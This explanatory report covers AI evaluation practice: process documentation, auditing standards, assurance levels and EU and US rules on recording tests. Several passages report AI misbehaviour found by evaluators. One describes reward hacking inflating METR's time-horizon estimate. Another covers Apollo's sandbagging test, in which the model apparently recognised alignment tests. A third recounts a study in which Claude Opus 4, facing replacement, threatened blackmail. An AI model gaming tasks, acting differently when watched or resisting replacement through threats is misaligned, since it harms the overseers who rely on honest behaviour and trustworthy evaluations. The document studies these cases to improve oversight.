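# Interoperable AI evaluation methods: why audits and regulation need shared process documentation

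## What is an AI evaluation, and when are two evaluators' methods interoperable?

An AI evaluation is a planned test that produces evidence about what an AI model or system can do, what it tends to do, or what harm it might cause. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that researchers typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions. If a model proves very good at hacking, for instance, they may release it with safeguards that make it refuse certain requests.

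Many organisations now run such tests, each using its own methods, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what goes into their reports. Auditors and regulators still have to work with the results. Their ability to do so depends on interoperability, which here roughly means that one party can understand and use another's test without having run it the same way.

### Who runs evaluations and who reads them

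A developer that tests its own model is a first-party evaluator. Its staff want to find faults while they can still fix them, but the company also wants to sell the model. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning and reporting evaluations, lists ways that commercial motive can bias the published results. A developer might report only the benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) where its system does well, or compare the system only with rivals it beats.

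Third-party evaluators are organisations separate from the developer, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. They bring specialist knowledge and have less reason to make the model look good. They still depend on the developer, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that the developer decides who gets access and in what form. Government bodies also run tests, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. They care about risks to the public and the quality of the measurement.

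Academics mostly want to understand how AI systems behave, and may have little interest in any particular product. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, contrast them with deployers, the businesses that put a model into use, who want to know whether it suits their customers and what they can charge for it. In the same scheme, regulators look for guarantees and safety information.

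An audit is a check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats an audit as a formalised process that draws on particular evaluations, though usage of the word varies. An auditor may run some tests, but much of the job is reviewing tests that other people ran.

These readers look for different things. In interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff for *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), nearly all the technical evaluators asked whether anyone could re-run a test. Every policy participant wanted to know who had reported the result and whether that party was independent. Evaluations with the same label can differ just as much in purpose. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) gives the example of red-teaming, or adversarial probing. Some people use it to discover harms nobody has thought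 of, which calls for a broad mix of testers working under few restrictions. Others use it to check a known safeguard, which calls for specialists and perhaps a fixed procedure. Someone who reads only that a model "passed red-teaming" cannot tell which of these took place.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a drug company wants to give its chemists a language model to consult, and hires a third-party evaluator to help it choose between an older model and a newer one. The steps in this example follow *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

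The evaluator starts from the purpose, here a choice between two models for one employer, and then defines the construct, the capability or property to measure. "Able to answer graduate-level science questions without looking anything up" is a better construct than "good at chemistry" because it is specific enough to test and makes clear what the test leaves out, such as planning an experiment.

The evaluator takes its test items, meaning the individual questions, from GPQA-Diamond, a public benchmark of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. This choice raises the problem of construct validity, or how far a test measures what it claims to measure, because chemists do not give an assistant four options to pick from. The questions are also public, so a model may have been trained on them. A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score too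 high for it to distinguish between them, so an evaluator choosing between leading models in late 2026 might well want something harder. GPQA-Diamond is useful here because its workings are simple and others have measured how much they matter.

The evaluator then decides how to put the questions. The prompt is the text that surrounds each question and tells the model how to answer, and the temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability by adjusting choices like these, adding tools or allowing repeated attempts. A well-known mistake is to tune the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score, which overstates what the model can do. The International Network therefore suggests, as a starting point, dividing the questions into three separate sets, with two to five for first experiments,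 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% held back until the final run.

With 198 questions that might mean 4, 144 and 50, which makes the score less precise. A score of 75% on all 198 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points. On 50 questions the standard error is about six, so a ten-point gap between the two models could be luck. An evaluator could reasonably skip the tuning and use every question for the score, or find a larger benchmark. Nobody can assess this judgement call without knowing that the evaluator made it.

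The evaluator runs the test with a harness, software that sends test items to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. Here the harness scores each answer by finding the letter A, B, C or D in it, usually by pattern matching. Free-form answers would need human graders, or a second model as grader with people checking a sample of its grades. In the analysis, the evaluator averages the scores, adds a margin of error and reads some of the transcripts, since a low score may only mean that a length limit cut the answers off. The evaluator then reports the result and what the company may conclude from it.

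These choices may not matter much for GPQA-Diamond. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four software libraries that run the test and finds a different prompt in each, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Epoch then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an openly available OpenAI model. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that is not statistically significant with so few questions.

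Tests of agents, which act over many steps with tools, are far more sensitive to the evaluator's choices. The evaluator must also choose a scaffold, the software that runs the agent and provides its tools. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, changing only the scaffold shifts scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Result documentation and process documentation

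Result documentation records the outputs of a finished evaluation, such as scores, settings and a description of the test. Process documentation records the decisions and steps of the evaluation, from its purpose to its conclusions, including the reasons for them and any changes made.

In the drug company's case, the final temperature of 0.5 and the final wording of the prompt are result fields. But suppose the evaluator had first tried and dropped three other prompts. Those prompts, and the reasons for dropping them, would be part of the process. One let the model answer in any form, and the harness could not find the letter in a fifth of the answers. Another asked for long reasoning, and the answers hit the length limit. The last included worked examples and did best on the tuning questions, but the evaluator dropped it because no chemist would type in worked examples.

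| Decision | Result documentation | Process documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | GPQA-Diamond, 50 questions in the final run | Which other benchmarks the evaluator considered, and why this one won |
| Prompt | Final wording | Three earlier wordings, how each did on the tuning questions, why each went |
| Temperature | 0.5 | The company's own software runs at 0.5, so the evaluator never tuned it |
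| Scoring | Pattern matching on the answer letter | The evaluator loosened the pattern after a pilot run, and noted the date |

Another tester who had only the result column could rerun the evaluation and would probably get a similar score. But they could not discover that the evaluator had tried four prompts on the newer model and then used the best one, unchanged, on the older model. The comparison would look fair because both models had identical settings, even though the evaluator had done all of the elicitation on the newer one. This is presumably why the International Network asks evaluators to record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and their reasons for the final choice.

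Reuel and colleagues make much the same distinction in their reporting cards. The cards cover information that is likely to appear in published material. Commitments made before a run, pilot runs and fixes made midway are recorded elsewhere, for example in a pre-registration, a time-stamped plan that the evaluator files before collecting data. Reuel and colleagues reason that evaluators will not adopt a form full of fields that published material cannot fill.

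### What interoperability is, and what it is not

Two evaluators' methods are interoperable when each evaluator can correctly interpret, check and use the other's evaluation, even if their methods differ. Interoperability is easy to confuse with three other conditions.

Evaluators' methods can be interoperable without everyone running the same test in the same way, and such uniformity would sometimes do harm. The International Network wants evaluators to score outputs by the same criteria whenever they compare models, but it allows different prompts, because evaluators learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly.

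Comparability is narrower than interoperability. Two scores are comparable when the differences in their set-ups are known and tolerable. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, so they are not comparable, and a ranking of models should not mix them. If readers know what each harness did, though, they can still interpret each score, and the methods are interoperable.

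An evaluation is reproducible if someone else can run it again from its record and get a consistent result. But a script can return the same number every time even if the reader can't tell what the number is meant to measure. Conversely, outsiders can't repeat a test of a model once its developer withdraws it, but a good record would still let an auditor judge how well the evaluator did the work.

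Interoperability comes in degrees, and it helps to separate four levels. The division is this reference's own.

1. **A shared file format.** One party's software can read the other's records. Batzner and colleagues built such a format, and had by May 2026 gathered results that came in 31 different ones.
2. **Shared names for the same model and test.** Reuel and colleagues found one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Unless someone matches the names, one model's results scatter across several entries.
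3. **Shared meanings of terms.** Both parties use a word for the same thing, or know that they do not.
4. **Enough procedural record to judge the other party's method.** A reader can see what the evaluator decided, when and why.

Two evaluators can use the same name for a metric but calculate it differently. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The formula is exp(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total prediction error over the text and *N* is the length of the text. Some evaluators count the length in words and others in tokens, the word fragments that models process. Batzner and colleagues show that for the model Llama-2-7B, the same *L* gives a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. Evaluators also use basic terms differently. The International Network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation", but notes that others call it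 a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. NIST has been asking the public for comments on what "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" should mean.

Methods can be interoperable at the first level but not at the fourth. If the drug company's evaluator converts the results into the Every Eval Ever format, the file will pass the automatic check with a model name, a benchmark and a score, even without a temperature. Batzner and colleagues chose to accept partial records because requiring complete ones would have excluded most existing results. Averaged across the 31 formats, the temperature field is filled in 23% of the time. Even a complete file would describe only a single run, with no set place to record the three abandoned prompts.

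The same team met this problem when it re-ran 14 benchmarks on three models and converted both the official results and its own to the common format. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for the Pythia models contained empty answers, all scored zero, while the new runs produced real answers and slightly better scores. On another, the official and new runs had used different examples from the same dataset. The common format revealed these mismatches, but Batzner and colleagues concede that their schema is not always enough to establish the cause when details of how a model was served are missing.

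The levels do not have to be met in order. A careful narrative report in a PDF can meet the fourth and fail the first, and an auditor examining one developer would probably prefer it to a tidy data file. A regulator monitoring hundreds of models would find the data file more useful, at least until a result looked wrong.

### The thesis

Carro and colleagues argue that even, or especially, if each stakeholder has its own methodology, "we need interoperability and mutual understanding, especially for auditing and regulation." They add that the field does not meet this need, because most evaluations lack process-oriented documentation. To address this, they propose a six-phase protocol that runs from goals to conclusions.

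The argument's normative claim is that different methodologies may coexist as long as outsiders can follow them, which requires a record of the process. Its factual claim is that this record is mostly missing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offers some support for the factual claim, describing consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility as "only beginning to emerge".

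A sceptic could accept the factual part and still doubt the remedy. Perhaps auditors would do better with access to the model and freedom to run their own tests. Perhaps a full set of results and settings is enough for most purposes, and a record of discarded prompts would take effort to keep but nobody would read it. Carro and colleagues themselves think their protocol is a poor fit for routine tests with settled methods and for work on very short deadlines. The following sections address these doubts, beginning with what an auditor can and cannot conclude from a score alone.

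## Why do auditors and regulators need the process as well as the score?

Auditors and regulators usually use a score as evidence of whether a model is safe enough to release or whether a company's claims about it are true. The case for also giving them a record of the process has four steps.

1. Evaluators can arrive at the same score by many different procedures.
2. Those procedures support different conclusions about the model.
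3. Without a record, an outsider cannot tell which procedure the evaluator used.
4. Anyone whose decision rests on the score therefore needs the record too.

An outsider can sometimes repeat the test, and a regulator can sometimes decide without knowing the procedure. If the regulator's limit is 50% and every reasonable way of running the test gives between 74% and 80%, as in Epoch AI's trials with GPQA-Diamond, the choice of prompt doesn't affect the decision. The record matters when reasonable procedures give scores on both sides of the limit. But a regulator has to know a fair amount about the procedure to tell whether that is the case.

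*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also argues that evaluation results must be auditable, because companies use them to approve a system's release or to withdraw it. The paper therefore treats the test suites, thresholds and grading logic as part of the compliance evidence.

### How many attempts did the model get?

Suppose a model solves each task in a set of hacking tasks with probability 0.3 per attempt, and that the attempts are independent. If the evaluator allows one attempt per task, the expected score is 30%. If the evaluator allows three and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the model fails a task only when all three attempts fail, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343. The expected score is then 1 − 0.343 = 65.7%.

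The numbers are useful for different purposes. A company that wants the model to work unattended should look at the 30%. Someone worried about criminals should probably look at the 65.7%, since an attacker can often see whether a break-in worked and try again. On average, the attacker would need 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts per success. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost per success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous if repeated attempts are cheap.

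Knowing that there were three attempts is not enough to convert one score into the other. If the model solves 30% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, it scores 30% under either rule. Mixtures of easy and hard tasks fall between 30% and 65.7%. A useful record therefore gives the number of attempts, the rule for combining them and, ideally, the outcome of each attempt on each task. All of this is result documentation, so a thorough list of settings and outputs would be enough here.

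### How many comparisons did the evaluator make?

Even a thorough list of settings would not reveal selective reporting. For example, an evaluator might compare a new model with an old one on 20 safety measures when the models do not differ on any of them. Each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, meaning that it looks statistically significant by luck. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The evaluator therefore has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference, and can publish that one alone.

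Every setting in the published report may be accurate, and anyone who repeats the analysis on the same outputs will get the same answer. A list of all 20 comparisons would expose the problem, because a reader could then apply a stricter test. Requiring each comparison to pass at 0.25% instead of 5% brings the chance of any false positive back down to about 5%, but the reader can't make that correction without knowing how many comparisons were run. A log the evaluator kept during the work is better than a list drawn up afterwards. A plan filed in advance is better still, because it also identifies the comparison the evaluator considered most important at the start.

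The 64% figure is a simplification because measures taken on the same two models usually overlap, which tends to lower it. It still stays above 5% unless all 20 are in effect the same measure. Similar concerns have a long history outside AI. Carro and colleagues point to medicine, where drug developers often hid or played down evidence of side effects, and to psychology, where selective reporting helped fill the literature with findings that do not replicate.

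### Real scores that depended on the procedure

OpenAI's playbook describes several cases from tests of its own models. In one, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable ones), estimated GPT-5.4's "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a person would take. METR first estimated about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The estimate depends heavily on which successes the reviewers disqualified, and readers can assess those decisions only if METR reports them.

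The UK's AI Security Institute found something similar with computing budgets. When it raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. Someone who saw only the smaller run might conclude that the model could not carry out an attack that it could manage with a larger budget.

The record of an evaluation can change how reassuring its score is. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model answered almost everything correctly even when it understood that high scores might block its deployment. Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces. In 52% of the samples, they contained moderate or stronger signs that the model had recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the comparison condition. The near-perfect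 score is less reassuring if the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

### What an auditor does with process records

At the most basic level, auditors use records to trace claims back to their evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer in its summary. METR also thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse answer options and question framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the non-public material that Anthropic supplied, including the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants and some internal monitoring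 results. A reader with only the published summary could hardly have checked how Anthropic counted the answers.

Tracing can also reveal a problem with wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's public report of August 2026 described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases fit 1.97, but they give quite different impressions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed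 the company's early warning threshold.

Auditors also look for tests that a developer ran but didn't report. Carro and colleagues note that recent system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside their models, give very little information about whether the developer tried other benchmarks. An auditor who has the run logs can compare them with the published list and ask about any missing tests, which may have an innocent explanation, such as a crashed run.

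To judge elicitation, an auditor needs to know which prompts and tools the evaluator tried, how large the budget was, and whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out. If performance was still rising, OpenAI recommends calling the result a lower bound.

Finally, an auditor can re-perform part of the work. Suppose a developer ran 20 evaluations and misdescribed five of them. An auditor who re-runs four at random has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the developer misdescribed only one, the chance drops to 20%. Good logs improve these odds because the auditor can start with evaluations that look unusual, such as one whose scoring rule changed late. But the auditor has to sample from a complete list, because an evaluation missing from the list can't be chosen for re-running.

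### The documentation rule in financial auditing

Financial auditors already have to document their process under International Standard on Auditing 230. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 230* (2013) requires enough documentation for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand the procedures, including their timing and extent; the results and evidence; and the significant matters that came up, with the conclusions and judgements the auditor reached. The Irish regulator's more recent version, IAASA's *ISA 230* (2023), keeps the same test. It defines an experienced auditor as someone with practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the relevant rules, the business environment and the industry's reporting issues.

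Several of the detailed requirements carry over to AI evaluation fairly directly.

| What ISA 230 requires of the auditor | A possible equivalent in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Identify the specific items tested | The version of the benchmark and the tasks in the final run |
| Record who did the work, who reviewed it, and when | Names or roles, with dates, for the runs, the grading and the reading of transcripts |
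| Explain how they dealt with information that conflicts with the conclusion | Runs or benchmarks that pointed the other way, and the reasons for discounting them |
| Delete nothing from the final file during the retention period, and log later changes with reasons | Raw outputs, and a dated note of any later change to the scoring |

The standard's guidance gives the example of an auditor who checks every 125th shipping report, starting from report number 12345. The auditor records the source, the starting point and the interval, so anyone can find the same reports. According to the guidance, documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate, and an auditor's spoken explanations are not adequate support on their own.

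The rule is also fairly modest. The FRC text describes documenting every judgement as neither necessary nor practicable, and auditors may leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. Under a rule like ISA 230, the drug company's evaluator could perhaps discard the exact wording of the rejected prompts, but would have to record that they had tuned the prompt on the newer model only, since this affects the conclusion. This partly answers the worry that evaluators will fill records with details nobody reads.

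The comparison is imperfect. ISA 230 governs the auditor's own file, which does not replace the company's accounting records. A developer's record of its evaluations is more like those accounting records, so the standard strictly supports only half of what Carro and colleagues want. AI evaluators will also have to spell out more, because they do not yet have the common standards that an "experienced auditor" shares with the person who did the work. Good paperwork also does not make an auditor independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites the Enron and Wirecard scandals as illustrations of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It adds that the profession still struggles with a focus on procedure that can miss systemic problems.

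### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want something like financial auditing for the leading AI companies, with independent auditors who use non-public information to verify safety and security claims. Auditors would document their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning so that another auditor could reproduce the approach. Each audit report would also state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how confident the auditor is and what the audit could have missed.

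| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of the model, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
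| AAL-2, moderate | At least months; samples of training and testing logs, internal documents, staff interviews | Sloppy safety practices; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and relevant decisions | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
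| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Process records make the most difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor can run private tests on the model but largely trusts the company's statements. An AAL-2 auditor also sees testing logs and re-runs a sample of the company's own evaluations, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to catch cherry-picking at this level. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not deliberately deceiving them, so a developer determined to fake its logs could probably pass the audit.

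They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027, but only with large investments.

### Access is not yet evidence

AI companies have recently promised outsiders much more access. NPR reports that at a meeting with President Trump, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but considers them weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

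Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that access produces useful results. Reviewers may have access to evidence that their readers cannot see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the reviewers interview its researchers and see sensitive internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers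 go faster.

METR therefore had evidence, while the public has METR's word and a table of the evidence that METR could and could not discuss. This is still valuable, and investors who rely on audited accounts are in a similar position. But ISA 230 exists partly so that an outside inspector can review the auditor's file later. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up an equivalent body to oversee AI auditors. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators working inside companies to be open about their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation.

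### Could auditors just run their own tests?

An auditor who distrusts a developer's records might prefer to ignore them and test the model directly. METR's review of the February risk report gives this approach some support. METR found the report's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because its own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key areas. Anthropic's records helped METR find flaws in the report's argument, but they were not enough to establish whether the risk was very low.

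External evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). An auditor with three weeks cannot repeat months of a developer's work and has to choose where to look. That choice is much easier with a record of what the developer has already tried.

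Some questions are also about what the company does rather than about the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version, shortly before release, miss dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally, as well as risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every deployment. An auditor can't find out whether a company followed its own release policy by prompting the model. When the auditor produces a new score, a regulator needs to know how many attempts and comparisons went into it, so the auditor needs to keep a record too.

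Still, when an auditor has good access and a narrow question, such as whether a particular model can write a particular kind of malicious code, running a new test is probably a better use of time than closely reading the developer's logs. A new test also offers some protection against false records.

### A full record can describe a bad test

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence there is that the test supports the claim. An evaluator can document a test perfectly without showing that it supports the claim. For example, a complete log of a model's answers to multiple-choice chemistry questions is still poor evidence that the model can plan an experiment. Carro and colleagues worry that factsheets filled in after an evaluation can "wash" questionable practices and give a false sense of quality.

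The usual argument for documenting an evaluation is that a record at least lets others find its faults. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many "scheming" evaluations, which test whether models secretly misbehave, for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. Critics can only notice a missing control condition if they know which conditions the researchers used. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that effective regulation also requires evaluators to state their assumptions explicitly. The record would then include the reasoning behind a test as well as its settings.

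This reply depends on someone reading the record. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes an Anthropic study in which Claude Opus 4, faced with replacement, threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair. Most of the news coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly to get it, even though the lead author talked openly about closing off the model's other options one by one. Regulators should read more carefully than that, but they need staff who can assess a methods section critically, and Brundage and colleagues note that most governments struggle to build and keep that expertise.

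### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Better records will achieve little if nobody acts on the findings. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center paper published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for evidence of such action. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks.

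Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

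The 86% counts a company as not having responded even if it fixed the problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. The share of findings that companies ignored could therefore be much lower, but outsiders cannot tell, because companies mostly leave no public record connecting a finding to a fix. An auditor following up a finding would need that record as much as the original test log.

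Requiring audits by law does not guarantee results either. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The Belfer Center paper compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for companies to respond to findings and fix problems, and for someone else to verify the fixes and follow up.

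## What do laws and official guidance ask evaluators to record?

The main laws on advanced AI in the EU and the US require companies to assess certain risks and record what they found, and in some cases how they found it, but none specifies a test that developers have to run. The EU's requirements are the most extensive, although most of the detail is in a voluntary code. California and New York mainly require summaries. US federal guidance covers the testing process in more detail, but evaluators don't have to follow it.

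| Instrument | Who keeps records, and for whom | Binding? | Process or result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and Annex XI | Companies with the most capable models, for the EU's AI Office | Yes | Results, with a description of the evaluation strategy |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Companies that sign it, for the AI Office | No, but it is the usual way to show compliance with the Act | Results and methods in a report; key decisions on request |
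| California's SB 53 | Large developers, for the public and a state office | Yes | Mostly summarised results |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, for the public and a state office | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly summarised results |
| NIST's draft guidance | Any evaluator, for whoever reads its reports | No | Process, from objectives to reporting |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies, for their own boards | No | Unspecified |

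### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Article 55* requires the provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, to evaluate it "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

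This would go a long way towards interoperability if evaluators all followed one standard protocol, because they could then read each other's results fairly easily. But the article names no protocol, and for many of the dangers in question hardly any standard one exists. Each provider has to work out what the state of the art is and hope that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, agrees.

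Annex XI of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to include in their technical documentation a detailed description of their evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. Providers may use public protocols or other methodologies, including private tests of their own design, if they describe them. They must keep this documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office on request.

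That is more than a score, but it is less clear whether "strategies" covers the decisions made during the evaluation. The annex doesn't explicitly require dates, abandoned runs or reasons for decisions. The drug company's evaluator from the earlier example could plausibly satisfy it by describing the final prompt, the scoring rule and the known weaknesses of multiple-choice questions, without mentioning the three prompts it dropped.

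The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change Article 55 or Annex XI.

### The Code of Practice

Much of the practical detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign and follow the Code to show that they meet the Act's requirements. ALLAI's policy summary, *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), describes it as voluntary but also as the default way to show compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. However, the July amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and says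 that they grant no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory following the Code has breached the Act.

A signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. In the report, the company gives all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. It also explains how it ran and scored each evaluation, what tasks it used, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with those of earlier versions and, where possible, with human scores. The company attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more.

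The requirement to report all relevant results should make cherry-picking harder. An evaluator who made 20 comparisons and found one "significant" difference would also have to report the other 19 if they concerned the same risk. But the company first decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office would have trouble disputing that decision without a list of everything the company ran.

Appendix 3 sets three standards for the evaluations behind the report:

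- **Internal validity:** the result is accurate for the test setting and free of methodological faults that could undermine it.
- **External validity:** the test is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- **Reproducibility:** someone else can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The Code gives examples of how to demonstrate each standard. For internal validity, a developer might show that its sample was large enough, report statistical significance or explain how it kept the test data out of training. For reproducibility, it might give the AI Office its evaluation code and data, or point to a successful replication by an outsider. Since these are only examples, two companies could claim to meet the same standard with quite different evidence. METR's 2025 sample safety framework for developers repeats the three standards and adds open-ended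 testing for unexpected behaviour. A company that adopts that wording still has to decide what would satisfy it.

While developing a model, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. The European Commission exempts these from Appendix 3 and applies the full standard only to the complete risk assessment. This is probably unavoidable, since few companies could run a full scientific study every few weeks. But the first sign of a dangerous ability may therefore come from a test with fairly sparse documentation.

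The Code comes closest to process documentation in Measure 10.1. Signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model's release. They also keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment, and of their reasons for treating a method as best practice or state of the art. They do not have to gather all this in one place until the AI Office asks for it.

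How useful this is depends on what companies count as a "key decision" and when they write it down. The Code's recital on serious incidents warns that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, which is a good reason to record decisions early. A discarded prompt can be lost in the same way. But the Code has no similar warning about ordinary evaluations, and it does not require anyone to file a plan before testing.

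Signatories must also have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice.

### How the EU has used its powers so far

The duties in Article 55 took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to run its own evaluations, and require a company to reduce a risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical conversations with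 companies as its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers when these conversations are not enough.

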